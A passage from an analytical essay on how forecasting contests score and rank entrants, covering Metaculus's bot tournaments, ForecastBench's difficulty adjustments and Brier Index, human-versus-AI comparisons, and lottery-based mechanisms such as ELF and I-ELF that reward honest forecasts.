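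Under the old method, a forecaster's share of the prize was proportional to e raised to the sum of her relative log scores, times the fraction of time she had a forecast in place. Because e^(ln p) = p, with only one question and a large field her prize was roughly proportional to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she thought the crowd's probability was slightly too low, she did best, on average, by claiming to be certain the event would happen.

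The new method adds up a forecaster's peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0, and pays in proportion to the square of the total. A negative total earns nothing. Metaculus says squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, and calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

Squaring also rewards risk. A certain total of 1,000 points is worth 1,000² = 1 million units of prize. An even chance of 500 or 1,500 has the same average but is worth 1.25 million. How much this distorts a single forecast depends on how many points the forecaster already has. Suppose she believes 70%, everyone else says 50%, and the rest of the prize pool stays fixed:

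| Her points from other questions | Forecast that maximizes her expected prize |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99.9% (the highest Metaculus allows) |
| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |

So Metaculus's claim holds up well for the leaders of a long tournament, and badly for someone with few points, who can lose little and gain a lot. (In contests that pay only the top place, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that even an arbitrarily large number of questions does not guarantee honesty.)

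Entrants can also gain by entering twice. Even without squaring, a perfect copy would nearly double a small entrant's prize, because both entries would win prizes. Squaring also gives the owner a reason to have the two entries take opposite sides of risky questions, since entries with 1,500 and 500 points earn 25% more between them than two with 1,000 each.

Metaculus relies on its entry rules to prevent this. Its general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. Its 2024 rules for AI systems allowed one bot per person or team, and its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allowed one prize-eligible bot per user.

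### Near-copies in the bot tournaments

Those bots compete in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI systems that forecast without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and outside developers competed for $50,000. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots itself (elsewhere it counts 65), mostly by giving different language models the same prompt. Eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools.

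House bots can't win prizes, but they count towards the average. Suppose the eleven R1 bots assign 40% to the outcome that occurs, and the other 162 bots all assign 60%. Each of the 162 gets a peer score of 2.6, compared with 0.25 if there were only one R1 bot.

This can't reorder bots that answer the same questions, since they all gain equally, but it favours bots that answer more questions. In Metaculus's results, Preseen-Chestnut came 5th with 4,162 points from 228 questions, and cassi came 6th with 4,093 points from 289. If the field's average had been just over 1.13 points lower on every question, cassi's 61 extra questions would have put it ahead of Preseen-Chestnut.

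For ten extra R1 bots to have that effect, they would need to score about 20 points per question worse than the rest. They probably weren't that bad, since R1 with its usual search tool averaged 3.2 points above the other house bots. But the example shows that someone could easily produce the effect by deliberately entering many weak bots.

Like CASP, Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. One bot that answered only 51 questions had an average score high enough for the top five but finished 41st.

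Entrants have also found ways to inflate the underlying raw score. On some numeric questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, the answer had to be a whole number, but the scoring treated it as continuous. Some bots put all their probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, which was hard to do by hand. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it found them.

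### Comparing one season with another

Peer scores, like CASP's z-scores, can't be compared directly between seasons. If half the field switches to a better model and gains 10 points per question, a bot whose forecasts are as good as before loses about 5.

Something like this seems to have happened to Metaculus's own bots. The one using OpenAI's o3 came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, with nearly the same prompt, it finished outside the top 20. Part of the drop may reflect worse forecasts, since a model's knowledge goes out of date, but outside developers had also become much better at building bots around the models.

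Scores from different contests also can't be compared. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9, and the community prediction on the main site averaged 14.8. But the bot was scored against other bots and the community prediction against people, so the higher score doesn't show that the bot was better.

Raw scores have a different weakness, because they depend on which questions are asked. The bots' scores against a fixed baseline fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which Metaculus attributed to having asked more uncertain questions.

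### Bots against professional forecasters

To measure progress, Metaculus compares the bots with a team of professional forecasters. It picks the top ten bots using only the questions the professionals don't answer, so that luck on the shared questions can't affect the selection. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and calculates 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred.

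| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, on a geometric average, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The difference between the bots and the professionals on the 99 shared questions in spring 2026 was not statistically significant. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

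These scores are easier to compare across seasons than peer scores, because adding a hundred weak bots would not change them. They are still relative, and the questions changed because the 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. But the gap fell from 20 points to about 1, which is hard to explain without a real improvement in the bots.

The individual results look better for people. When Metaculus ranked everyone together by total peer score, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, partly because the ranking used totals. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the professionals had, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

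### Ranking the models themselves

A bot's result depends on its developer's work as well as its language model. To compare models, Metaculus removed the outside bots from the spring results and scored the house bots against each other. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first with 11.3 points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, but their 95% intervals (7.2 to 15.5 and 6.4 to 11.5) overlap a good deal.

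With the outside bots removed, the eleven R1 bots make up about a sixth of the field, so these near-copies affect scores more. In the earlier example, the ten extra copies would raise everyone else's score by more than 6 points instead of 2.3. The ranking is still fairly reliable because most house bots answered nearly every question. The difference between two bots' scores is more reliable than the scores themselves. In all eight pairs where Metaculus ran the same model with standard and higher reasoning effort, the higher setting did better, and changing the other entrants could not have reversed that on questions both bots answered.

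For comparisons over time, Metaculus keeps a separate model leaderboard. It compares models' log scores head to head and derives a skill score from the differences, with GPT-4o arbitrarily set to 0. It counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first one, so that older models' scores don't fall as their knowledge becomes outdated. Because GPT-4o's score is fixed, new entrants don't automatically lower everyone else's score, as they do when scores are measured against an average. ForecastBench addresses the same problem by adjusting for the difficulty of questions.

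The two rankings don't always agree. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* has shown Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.1 on the model leaderboard, but Opus 4.5 missed the top 12 among the house bots in spring. The leaderboard is probably the better guide to the models because it draws on more questions. However, its human baselines can move as new questions resolve, and they make the bots look worse against humans than the team contest does: as of May 2026, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the professionals were still ahead and the bots were close to the community prediction.

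## ForecastBench: adjusting scores for question difficulty

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, compares language models released years apart. Many pairs of its entrants have never answered the same question, whereas most of Metaculus's house bots answer nearly the same questions within a season. To make the scores comparable, the Institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts for it.

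ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions", taken from Metaculus, similar forecasting platforms, and prediction markets such as Polymarket. The rest are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series. A typical one asks whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next month. Each dataset question can require forecasts for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

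Entrants have little room to choose their questions. Teams get the questions at midnight UTC and must submit by the end of the same day, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) originally required models to answer every question in *ForecastBench*. If a model skipped a market question, they filled in the crowd's forecast so that nobody would gain an advantage by scraping it from the website.

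They also recruited superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to forecast 200 of the questions in July 2024. The superforecasters clearly beat the best language models of the time. Both groups answered the same 200 questions, so their scores could be compared without adjusting for difficulty. Comparing the superforecasters with later models requires an adjustment.

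### Why raw averages mislead

A forecaster who knows and reports the exact probability expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss but only 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. So a forecaster with no insight who gets only the rare events will look far better than a skilled one who gets only coin tosses, even if the skilled one brings her score down to 0.15.

Uncertain questions also dominate the average when everyone answers the same ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a set with 50 rare events and 50 coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, which is the better score.

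In real data, Brier scores vary much more with the question than with the model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation to the question and 0.5% to the model, though the second figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven models. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variation to question difficulty.

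Murphy's remedy is to compare two systems only on questions that both answered. This is the safest method where it is possible. But GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered.

### Two estimates of difficulty

For a market question, the Institute measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. If the market price implies a probability of 80% and the event doesn't happen, the market's Brier score is 0.64. An entrant who said 70% has a raw score of 0.49 and an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. A negative adjusted score means the entrant beat the market.

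Like the peer score, this subtraction preserves the incentive to report honestly, but it doesn't depend on the other entrants' forecasts. If C joins the leaderboard, the adjusted market scores of A and B don't change.

The method assumes that markets are equally accurate in every period. If traders became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, a forecaster who matched the market in 2026 would be better than one who matched it in 2024, but both would score zero.

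*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a post on Nuño Sempere's forum that reanalyzes ForecastBench's public data, explains that the market method applies only to the tournament leaderboard, where developers can use any tools they like. The Institute also has a baseline leaderboard, which it plans to retire, for plain models without tools or market prices. On that leaderboard, it estimates the difficulty of market questions the same way it does for dataset questions.

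Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a two-way fixed effects model:

score of entrant i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + error

Here aᵢ is the entrant's effect (lower is better) and gⱼ is the question's effect (higher means harder). A least-squares fit to the scores estimates all the effects together. If everyone answers every question, ranking entrants by their effects gives the same order as ranking them by their raw averages. Otherwise, the fit estimates how hard the questions were from the entrants who answered more than one.

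Forecasting researchers had already used item response models for this purpose. *An IRT forecasting model* estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates good forecasters from bad ones. The two-way model leaves out the second estimate and assumes that a hard question worsens everyone's score by the same number of points.

### When the order depends on a third entrant

Suppose A answers only question 1 and scores 0.10, while B answers only question 2 and scores 0.20. Their raw scores can't show which is better, because question 2 may be harder. A third entrant, L, answers both questions, so L's scores can help compare their difficulty.

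| L on question 1 | L on question 2 | Extra difficulty of question 2 | A minus L | B minus L | Better entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | B |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | A |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.30 | A |

In the first row, L does much worse on question 2, so the model estimates that the question is hard and gives B a lot of credit. In the second row, L does only slightly worse on it, and A comes out ahead even though neither A nor B has changed a forecast. The ranking therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and B's owner would have a reason to enter L and make it forecast badly on question 2.

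The third row shows why a uniformly weak entrant does no such harm. L is now worse by 0.30 on both questions, but the difference between its two scores is still 0.05. The model attributes the extra 0.30 to L's own effect and leaves the difficulty estimates alone, so A's lead over B is the same as in the second row. (Under Metaculus's peer score, weak bots can help whichever entrants answer the most questions.)

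A single L would have little influence on a leaderboard with many entrants. If n entrants answer both questions, the estimated difference in difficulty is the average of their n score differences. When n is 100, an entrant that deliberately does 0.30 worse on question 2 shifts the estimate by only 0.003.

A shared bias is more worrying, because averaging doesn't remove it. Language models' knowledge becomes outdated, so a model that stays on the benchmark for long may do worse on later questions even if they are no harder. That makes the later questions look harder, which improves the adjusted scores of new models that answer them. Suppose a chain of four models connects the superforecasters to a new entrant, and each model's score gets 0.005 worse in this way during its time on the benchmark. The new entrant's adjusted score then improves by 0.02, which is as large as the superforecasters'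 lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025.

The Institute limits this problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that rankings are still less certain when entrants share few questions.

### How well the adjustment works

The Institute tested its method in a simulation, where the researchers know the true ranking and can check how closely each score reproduces it. They sampled questions under several scenarios. In some, the market's view of which questions were hard differed from the forecasters' experience by more than the median amount, and in others by less. Dominus reports the rank correlations with the truth, where 1 would be a perfect match:

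| Score | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier | 0.64 |

This is a large improvement over the plain Brier score. The peer score probably does worse than the adjusted score because it also depends on how strong the field was on each question.

On ForecastBench's real data, Dominus found that subtracting the market's full Brier score corrects too much for difficulty. When the market's score on a question is worse by 0.10, the average entrant's is worse by only about 0.067. An average entrant with harder questions will therefore look better than an identical one with easier questions. Its score relative to the market is about 0.035 better on the questions where the market is least certain than on those where it is most certain. That difference is twice the superforecasters'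 lead over the market.

But this seems to have made almost no difference to the superforecasters' score. The effect is much smaller for strong entrants, and the superforecasters had fewer near-certain questions but more in the middle of the range, so those two differences nearly cancelled out. Reweighting their questions to match the full pool would change their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

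### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the Institute began to publish scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. At the time, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and the best models 0.103, which convert to index scores of 70.6 and 67.9. Index scores are not percentages of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but scores only 51.

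Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores, but they corrected this after two readers objected. With a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index is 100 times the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the faulty rule from the Metaculus FAQ, under which a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should report 100%.

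The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. A forecaster who believes 70% on each of two independent questions still maximizes her expected index by claiming certainty on both. With ten such questions her best report is about 72%, and with hundreds it is almost exactly 70%. ForecastBench entrants answer hundreds, so the flaw is mostly harmless. It also doesn't affect the ranking, because the Institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. If it converted each question's score separately and averaged the results, forecasters would still gain by exaggerating, no matter how many questions there were.

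Comparing scores from different dates is a more serious problem. Adjusted market scores can be negative, so before taking the square root the Institute adds C, the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions:

market index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)).

C changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026 it rose 37%, from about 0.056 to 0.077. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, since they had made their forecasts in 2024, but their published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6.

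This can't reorder entrants on the same day, because C is the same for everyone, but it can mislead people who compare scores from different months. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the best system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. That was a point ahead of the superforecasters' August score, but it looks well behind if compared with their April score.

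### Copying the market price

For the tournament leaderboard, the Institute includes a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, and some models repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about half a percentage point of the price. This was enough to make it the best language model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

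Subtracting the market's score doesn't solve this. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, points out that the subtraction doesn't change the order of models that answered the same questions, so the best copier can still come first.

The subtraction provides a useful zero point. An entrant who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, or 72.3 on the August index. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, so an entrant who copied it would score about 70.9. Dominus calls this score the "copier line" and recommends drawing it on the leaderboard.

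The Institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. Their median index is 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Many of the models given the price would apparently score a few points higher if they copied it unchanged.

Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The adjusted scores use the newer price from the due date, so an entrant that perfectly copied the price it was shown could be among the 442. Dominus's description of these entrants as losing to the price they were shown is therefore not quite accurate. Most entries still did poorly in a direct comparison with the copier line, with 204 of the 273 on the leaderboard at or below it.

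The two best adjusted scores were Cassi's −0.0220 and the superforecasters' −0.0173. Each beats the market if tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. Pure copying can't explain Cassi's score, since a perfect copy of even the newer price would only score zero.

The preprint on market prices instead predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds a model's forecast and measures how much the average log score improves. Over 25 rounds, frontier models improved the score by only about 0.001, with no upward trend since 2024. The superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, although that figure comes from one round with 56 market questions. Outside systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than the standard models, but the evidence is weak.

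Murphy also compared leading systems with a simple baseline that used market prices for market questions and historical base rates for dataset questions. Across 400 questions from late 2025, only Murphy's system beat this baseline significantly overall. An earlier Cassi system and xAI's Grok 4.20 also beat the baseline, but by margins that could have been luck. The test may have favoured Murphy's system a little, because he ran it after the events, with filters to keep out later information, while the rivals had submitted their forecasts in advance.

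### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, had also passed the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for the overall difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

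A high p-value means that the data can't distinguish between two forecasters, which can happen even if one is moderately better. On market questions, the human scores in the comparison come from just 57 resolved questions. The Institute warned that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot, and that extrapolating from superforecasts made in 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the Institute was comparing improving machines with people's performance from two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. *Not So Fast* also objected that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were really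 dataset questions, and that the Institute had not addressed copying.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right about the snapshot, and the lack of teamwork probably held the superforecasters back. The copying argument is weaker because the superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

The design also favoured people by comparing a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters. A reader of Bastani and colleagues objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was unfair, since combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. The objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

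Good Judgment's favourite evidence was a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, while Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the sample is small.

Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That claim had become outdated. The spring 2026 contest was a near-tie, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points per question in the summer (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

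The Metaculus results are better evidence than ForecastBench's that people and bots are nearly equally accurate, because the people and bots on Metaculus answered the same questions. However, the Metaculus results are for a team of the ten best bots, and the professionals they were compared with are not the same people as ForecastBench's superforecasters.

The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently reported no results by early December. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November, Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but he still linked to the July post for ForecastBench. If the new round gives superforecasters and AI forecasters the same questions, as in 2024, the Institute can compare them without estimating difficulty.

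## Contests with one prize: Kaggle's basketball forecasts and the theory behind them

Many contests pay only the top finishers, and subtracting the field's average score isn't enough to make entrants report what they believe.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one every spring on the US college basketball championship, known as March Madness. Entrants submit a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams. *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (Arfa and Femiano, 2015) explains that Kaggle used the log score with its sign reversed, so lower was better. A forecast that gave a team a 75% chance scored 0.29 if the team won and 1.39 if it lost.

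Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won the 2017 contest against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. The top five won prizes. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely submissions. He then, in his words, "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces part of Landgraf's interview with Kaggle. He simulated the games and the rival entries 10,000 times, and estimated that his honest forecast had a 15% chance of reaching the top five, compared with 25% for his optimized submission. The 25% figure was for two entries, which Kaggle allowed, so part of the gain came from entering twice. He had trained his model of the rivals on data from 2015, and the 2017 field was stronger than it predicted, although the fifth-place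 score was about what he expected.

The contest has grown a good deal since. LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, counts 3,485 entries in this year's.

### Exaggerating to win

In the earlier example with one event and one prize, a forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. She raises her chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8 by reporting anything above 90% instead of 80%. But her rival can exaggerate too. If she reports 95%, the rival gains by reporting 96%, and this continues until both report 100%. Each then wins half the time. Neither gains by lowering the report, because the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen.

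Most forecasters presumably care about accuracy as well as winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled people who receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating a rival, and found that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Even a very small bonus can be enough. In the example, moving from 80% to just above 90% lowers the forecaster's expected quadratic score by 0.01 and raises her chance of winning by 0.6. She should exaggerate if first place is worth more than a sixtieth of a point to her, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns one point.

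Competitive forecasters can therefore look overconfident when they aren't. If someone says 90% whenever she believes 80%, those events will happen about 80% of the time. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that a decision maker who knows this can convert the 90% back to 80%. That requires knowing how much each forecaster exaggerates, which may depend on how badly they want to win.

In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when many people with the same information compete. Once the field is large enough, everyone reports 0% or 100% on every event. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that an event has an 80% chance. In equilibrium, 80 of them say 100% and 20 say 0%, which gives each a 1% chance of the prize. Someone who honestly says 80% can't win, because someone else always has a perfect score.

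The argument works only if at least one entrant has picked each possible combination of outcomes, so the field must be very large when there are many events. Ten events can turn out in 1,024 different ways. The 2017 basketball contest had far too few entrants to cover every combination, so this result doesn't mean that they should all have reported certainties.

### The best forecaster often loses

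The winner of a contest may not be the best forecaster, even if nobody exaggerates. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an event with a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is exactly right but can't win unless she reports 0% or 100% instead.

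This problem can persist even over 100 questions. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament of that length with 300 honest contestants. Their typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast missed the true probability by that much, up or down at random. In a match between two contestants, someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But the tournament's winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

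The explanation is that the best contestants make nearly identical forecasts and get nearly identical scores, while the scores of the many weaker contestants vary more, and some get lucky. Suppose the true probability is 50% on all 100 questions. A perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random on each question has an expected total of 26, but about a 15% chance of scoring below 25. With 20 such people, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%.

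Aldous found that this depends on the field including extremely accurate contestants. When the errors ranged from 15 to 45 points instead, better contestants did win more often, though the winner was still among the very best less often than one might guess. The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so weak forecasters have fewer independent chances to get lucky.

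Evidence from real tournaments also suggests that a high rank reflects skill. The Good Judgment Project selected the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters, and they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years. However, picking a group of good forecasters is much easier than picking the single best one.

### Why a fixed rule can't make honesty strictly best

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive-compatible. A contest is deterministic if the forecasts and outcomes completely determine the winner, and strictly incentive-compatible if an honest report gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning than any other report.

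The proof works by counting. Hold the rivals' forecasts fixed and consider a single event. Each report a forecaster could make falls into one of four classes: it wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so at least two of them, say 62% and 63%, fall into the same class. If she believes 62%, reporting 63% gives her exactly the same chance of winning as reporting 62%. With m events there are 2^m possible sets of outcomes and so 2^(2^m) classes, a huge but finite number.

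This result doesn't show that every deterministic contest rewards lying. For example, a contest that always gave the prize to the first person to register would give entrants no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one event and n entrants, the organizer does the following:

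1. Score every forecast with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as the quadratic score.
2. Subtract from each entrant's score the average score of the others, as in the competitive scoring rules of *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.
3. Give each entrant a chance of 1/n, plus 1/n times this difference.
4. Draw the winner using those chances.

As a formula, with Sᵢ for entrant i's score:

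chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the others).

The differences add up to zero across the field, so the chances add up to 1. No difference can be lower than −1, so no chance is negative. An entrant's chance of winning is her score relative to the others' average, rescaled, so she maximizes it by forecasting honestly. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either gets the prize or doesn't, and everyone prefers a higher chance of getting it.

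Here are the results for the forecasts of 80% and 90%:

| | Quadratic scores | Chance for the 80% forecaster | Chance for the 90% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.96 and 0.99 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.36 and 0.19 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

The forecaster who believes 80% expects to win with probability 0.8 × 0.485 + 0.2 × 0.585 = 0.505. If she exaggerated to 95%, her chance would fall to 0.494.

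The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it is bad at picking the better forecaster. If the true probability is 80% and her rival forecasts 90%, she wins only 50.5% of the time with a forecast of exactly 80%, barely better than a coin toss. An ordinary contest would do worse in this case, since she would win only 20% of the time if both forecast honestly. Witkowski and colleagues proved that with two forecasters and one event, no other incentive-compatible contest can pick the better forecaster more often if it treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their forecasts and never favours the less accurate one.

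With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 has at most a 2% chance. The limit stays at 2/n if the organizer extends ELF to many events by averaging each entrant's chances across them.

#### One lottery for each event

The second mechanism in the same paper, I-ELF (the I is for "independent-event"), avoids this limit. The organizer runs a separate ELF lottery for every event, gives the winner of each lottery one point, and awards the prize to whoever has the most points. Better forecasters win more lotteries on average, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows.

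I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the events as independent, so that learning the outcome of one event, or the rivals' forecasts for it, wouldn't change their expectations about another. This condition is needed because a point matters most when the race is close. If a forecaster thinks the race will be closer in a year when the favourites do well, she should give more weight to that possibility and shade her forecasts towards the favourites. Basketball games in a knockout tournament are not independent, because a team that is stronger than people thought in the first round is probably still stronger than they thought in the second.

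#### The log score doesn't fit

A lottery of this kind also can't use the log score, because scores that can fall to minus infinity can't be rescaled into probabilities between 0 and 1. Witkowski and colleagues proved that this limitation extends beyond ELF. If a contest treats entrants alike, responds smoothly to their forecasts and is strictly incentive-compatible, it can't always give the better chance of winning to the forecaster with the higher expected log score.

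An organizer who uses the log score would therefore have to switch to something like the quadratic score, which can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and one person says 0% while another says 15%. The 0% forecast has the better expected quadratic score because it is closer to 5%, but its expected log score is minus infinity.

### How many events a lottery needs

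Suppose the two forecasters from the example each repeat their forecast on many independent events, all with a true probability of 80%. If both are honest, an ordinary contest needs about 170 events to have a 95% chance of picking the better forecaster. I-ELF needs about 27,000, because it replaces the scores with lottery draws, which lose most of the information in the scores.

In the original analysis, the number of events needed with n entrants was proportional to n² log n. In 2021 Frongillo and colleagues reduced this to n log n and showed that I-ELF can't do better. (They call the mechanism ELF; I-ELF is the later paper's name for it.) An ordinary contest in which everyone is honest needs a number proportional only to log n.

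They also propose a different lottery, based on a machine-learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. The organizer adds up each entrant's quadratic scores and draws a winner with probability proportional to

e^(η × total score).

The organizer chooses η. If η is small, one forecast hardly affects anyone's chances, and forecasters do best by staying within 4η of their true beliefs. A larger η makes the lottery favour high scorers more strongly but allows more exaggeration.

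Their formulas give the following numbers for 442 entrants, the field size they cite for Kaggle's 2017 contest. The goal is a 95% chance that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Method | Events that are enough |
|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,800 |
| Multiplicative weights | 196,000 |
| I-ELF | 2.3 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need far fewer events. But the goal isn't demanding, since a forecaster who was 30 percentage points off on every event would meet it even if the best entrant were perfect.

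Frongillo and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights removes the loss from strategic behaviour, up to a constant factor. That constant is about 100 in this case, which matters a lot to an organizer. To keep forecasts within one percentage point of entrants' beliefs, η would have to be 0.0025. Someone who beat her only rival by 10 points, an enormous lead in a basketball tournament, would then win the prize 50.6% of the time.

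The Kaggle contest has been described as equivalent to 2,278 binary events, one for each possible pairing of the 68 teams. That number is too high, because a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games and the other pairings never have a result. Under I-ELF, a perfect forecaster among 441 terrible ones would have a 2 in 442 chance of winning the point for each game. She could expect about 0.3 points from the whole tournament and would most likely get none.

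Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adapted I-ELF to a setting where an organizer chooses one of N forecasters to rely on in each of T rounds. With this method, the organizer loses at most about √(TN) in total accuracy compared with always using the best forecaster. Multiplicative weights, which is only approximately honest, has a smaller bound that grows with √(T log N). The researchers suspect that no exactly honest method can improve on the √(TN) bound, but they haven't proved it.

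### An alternative without a lottery

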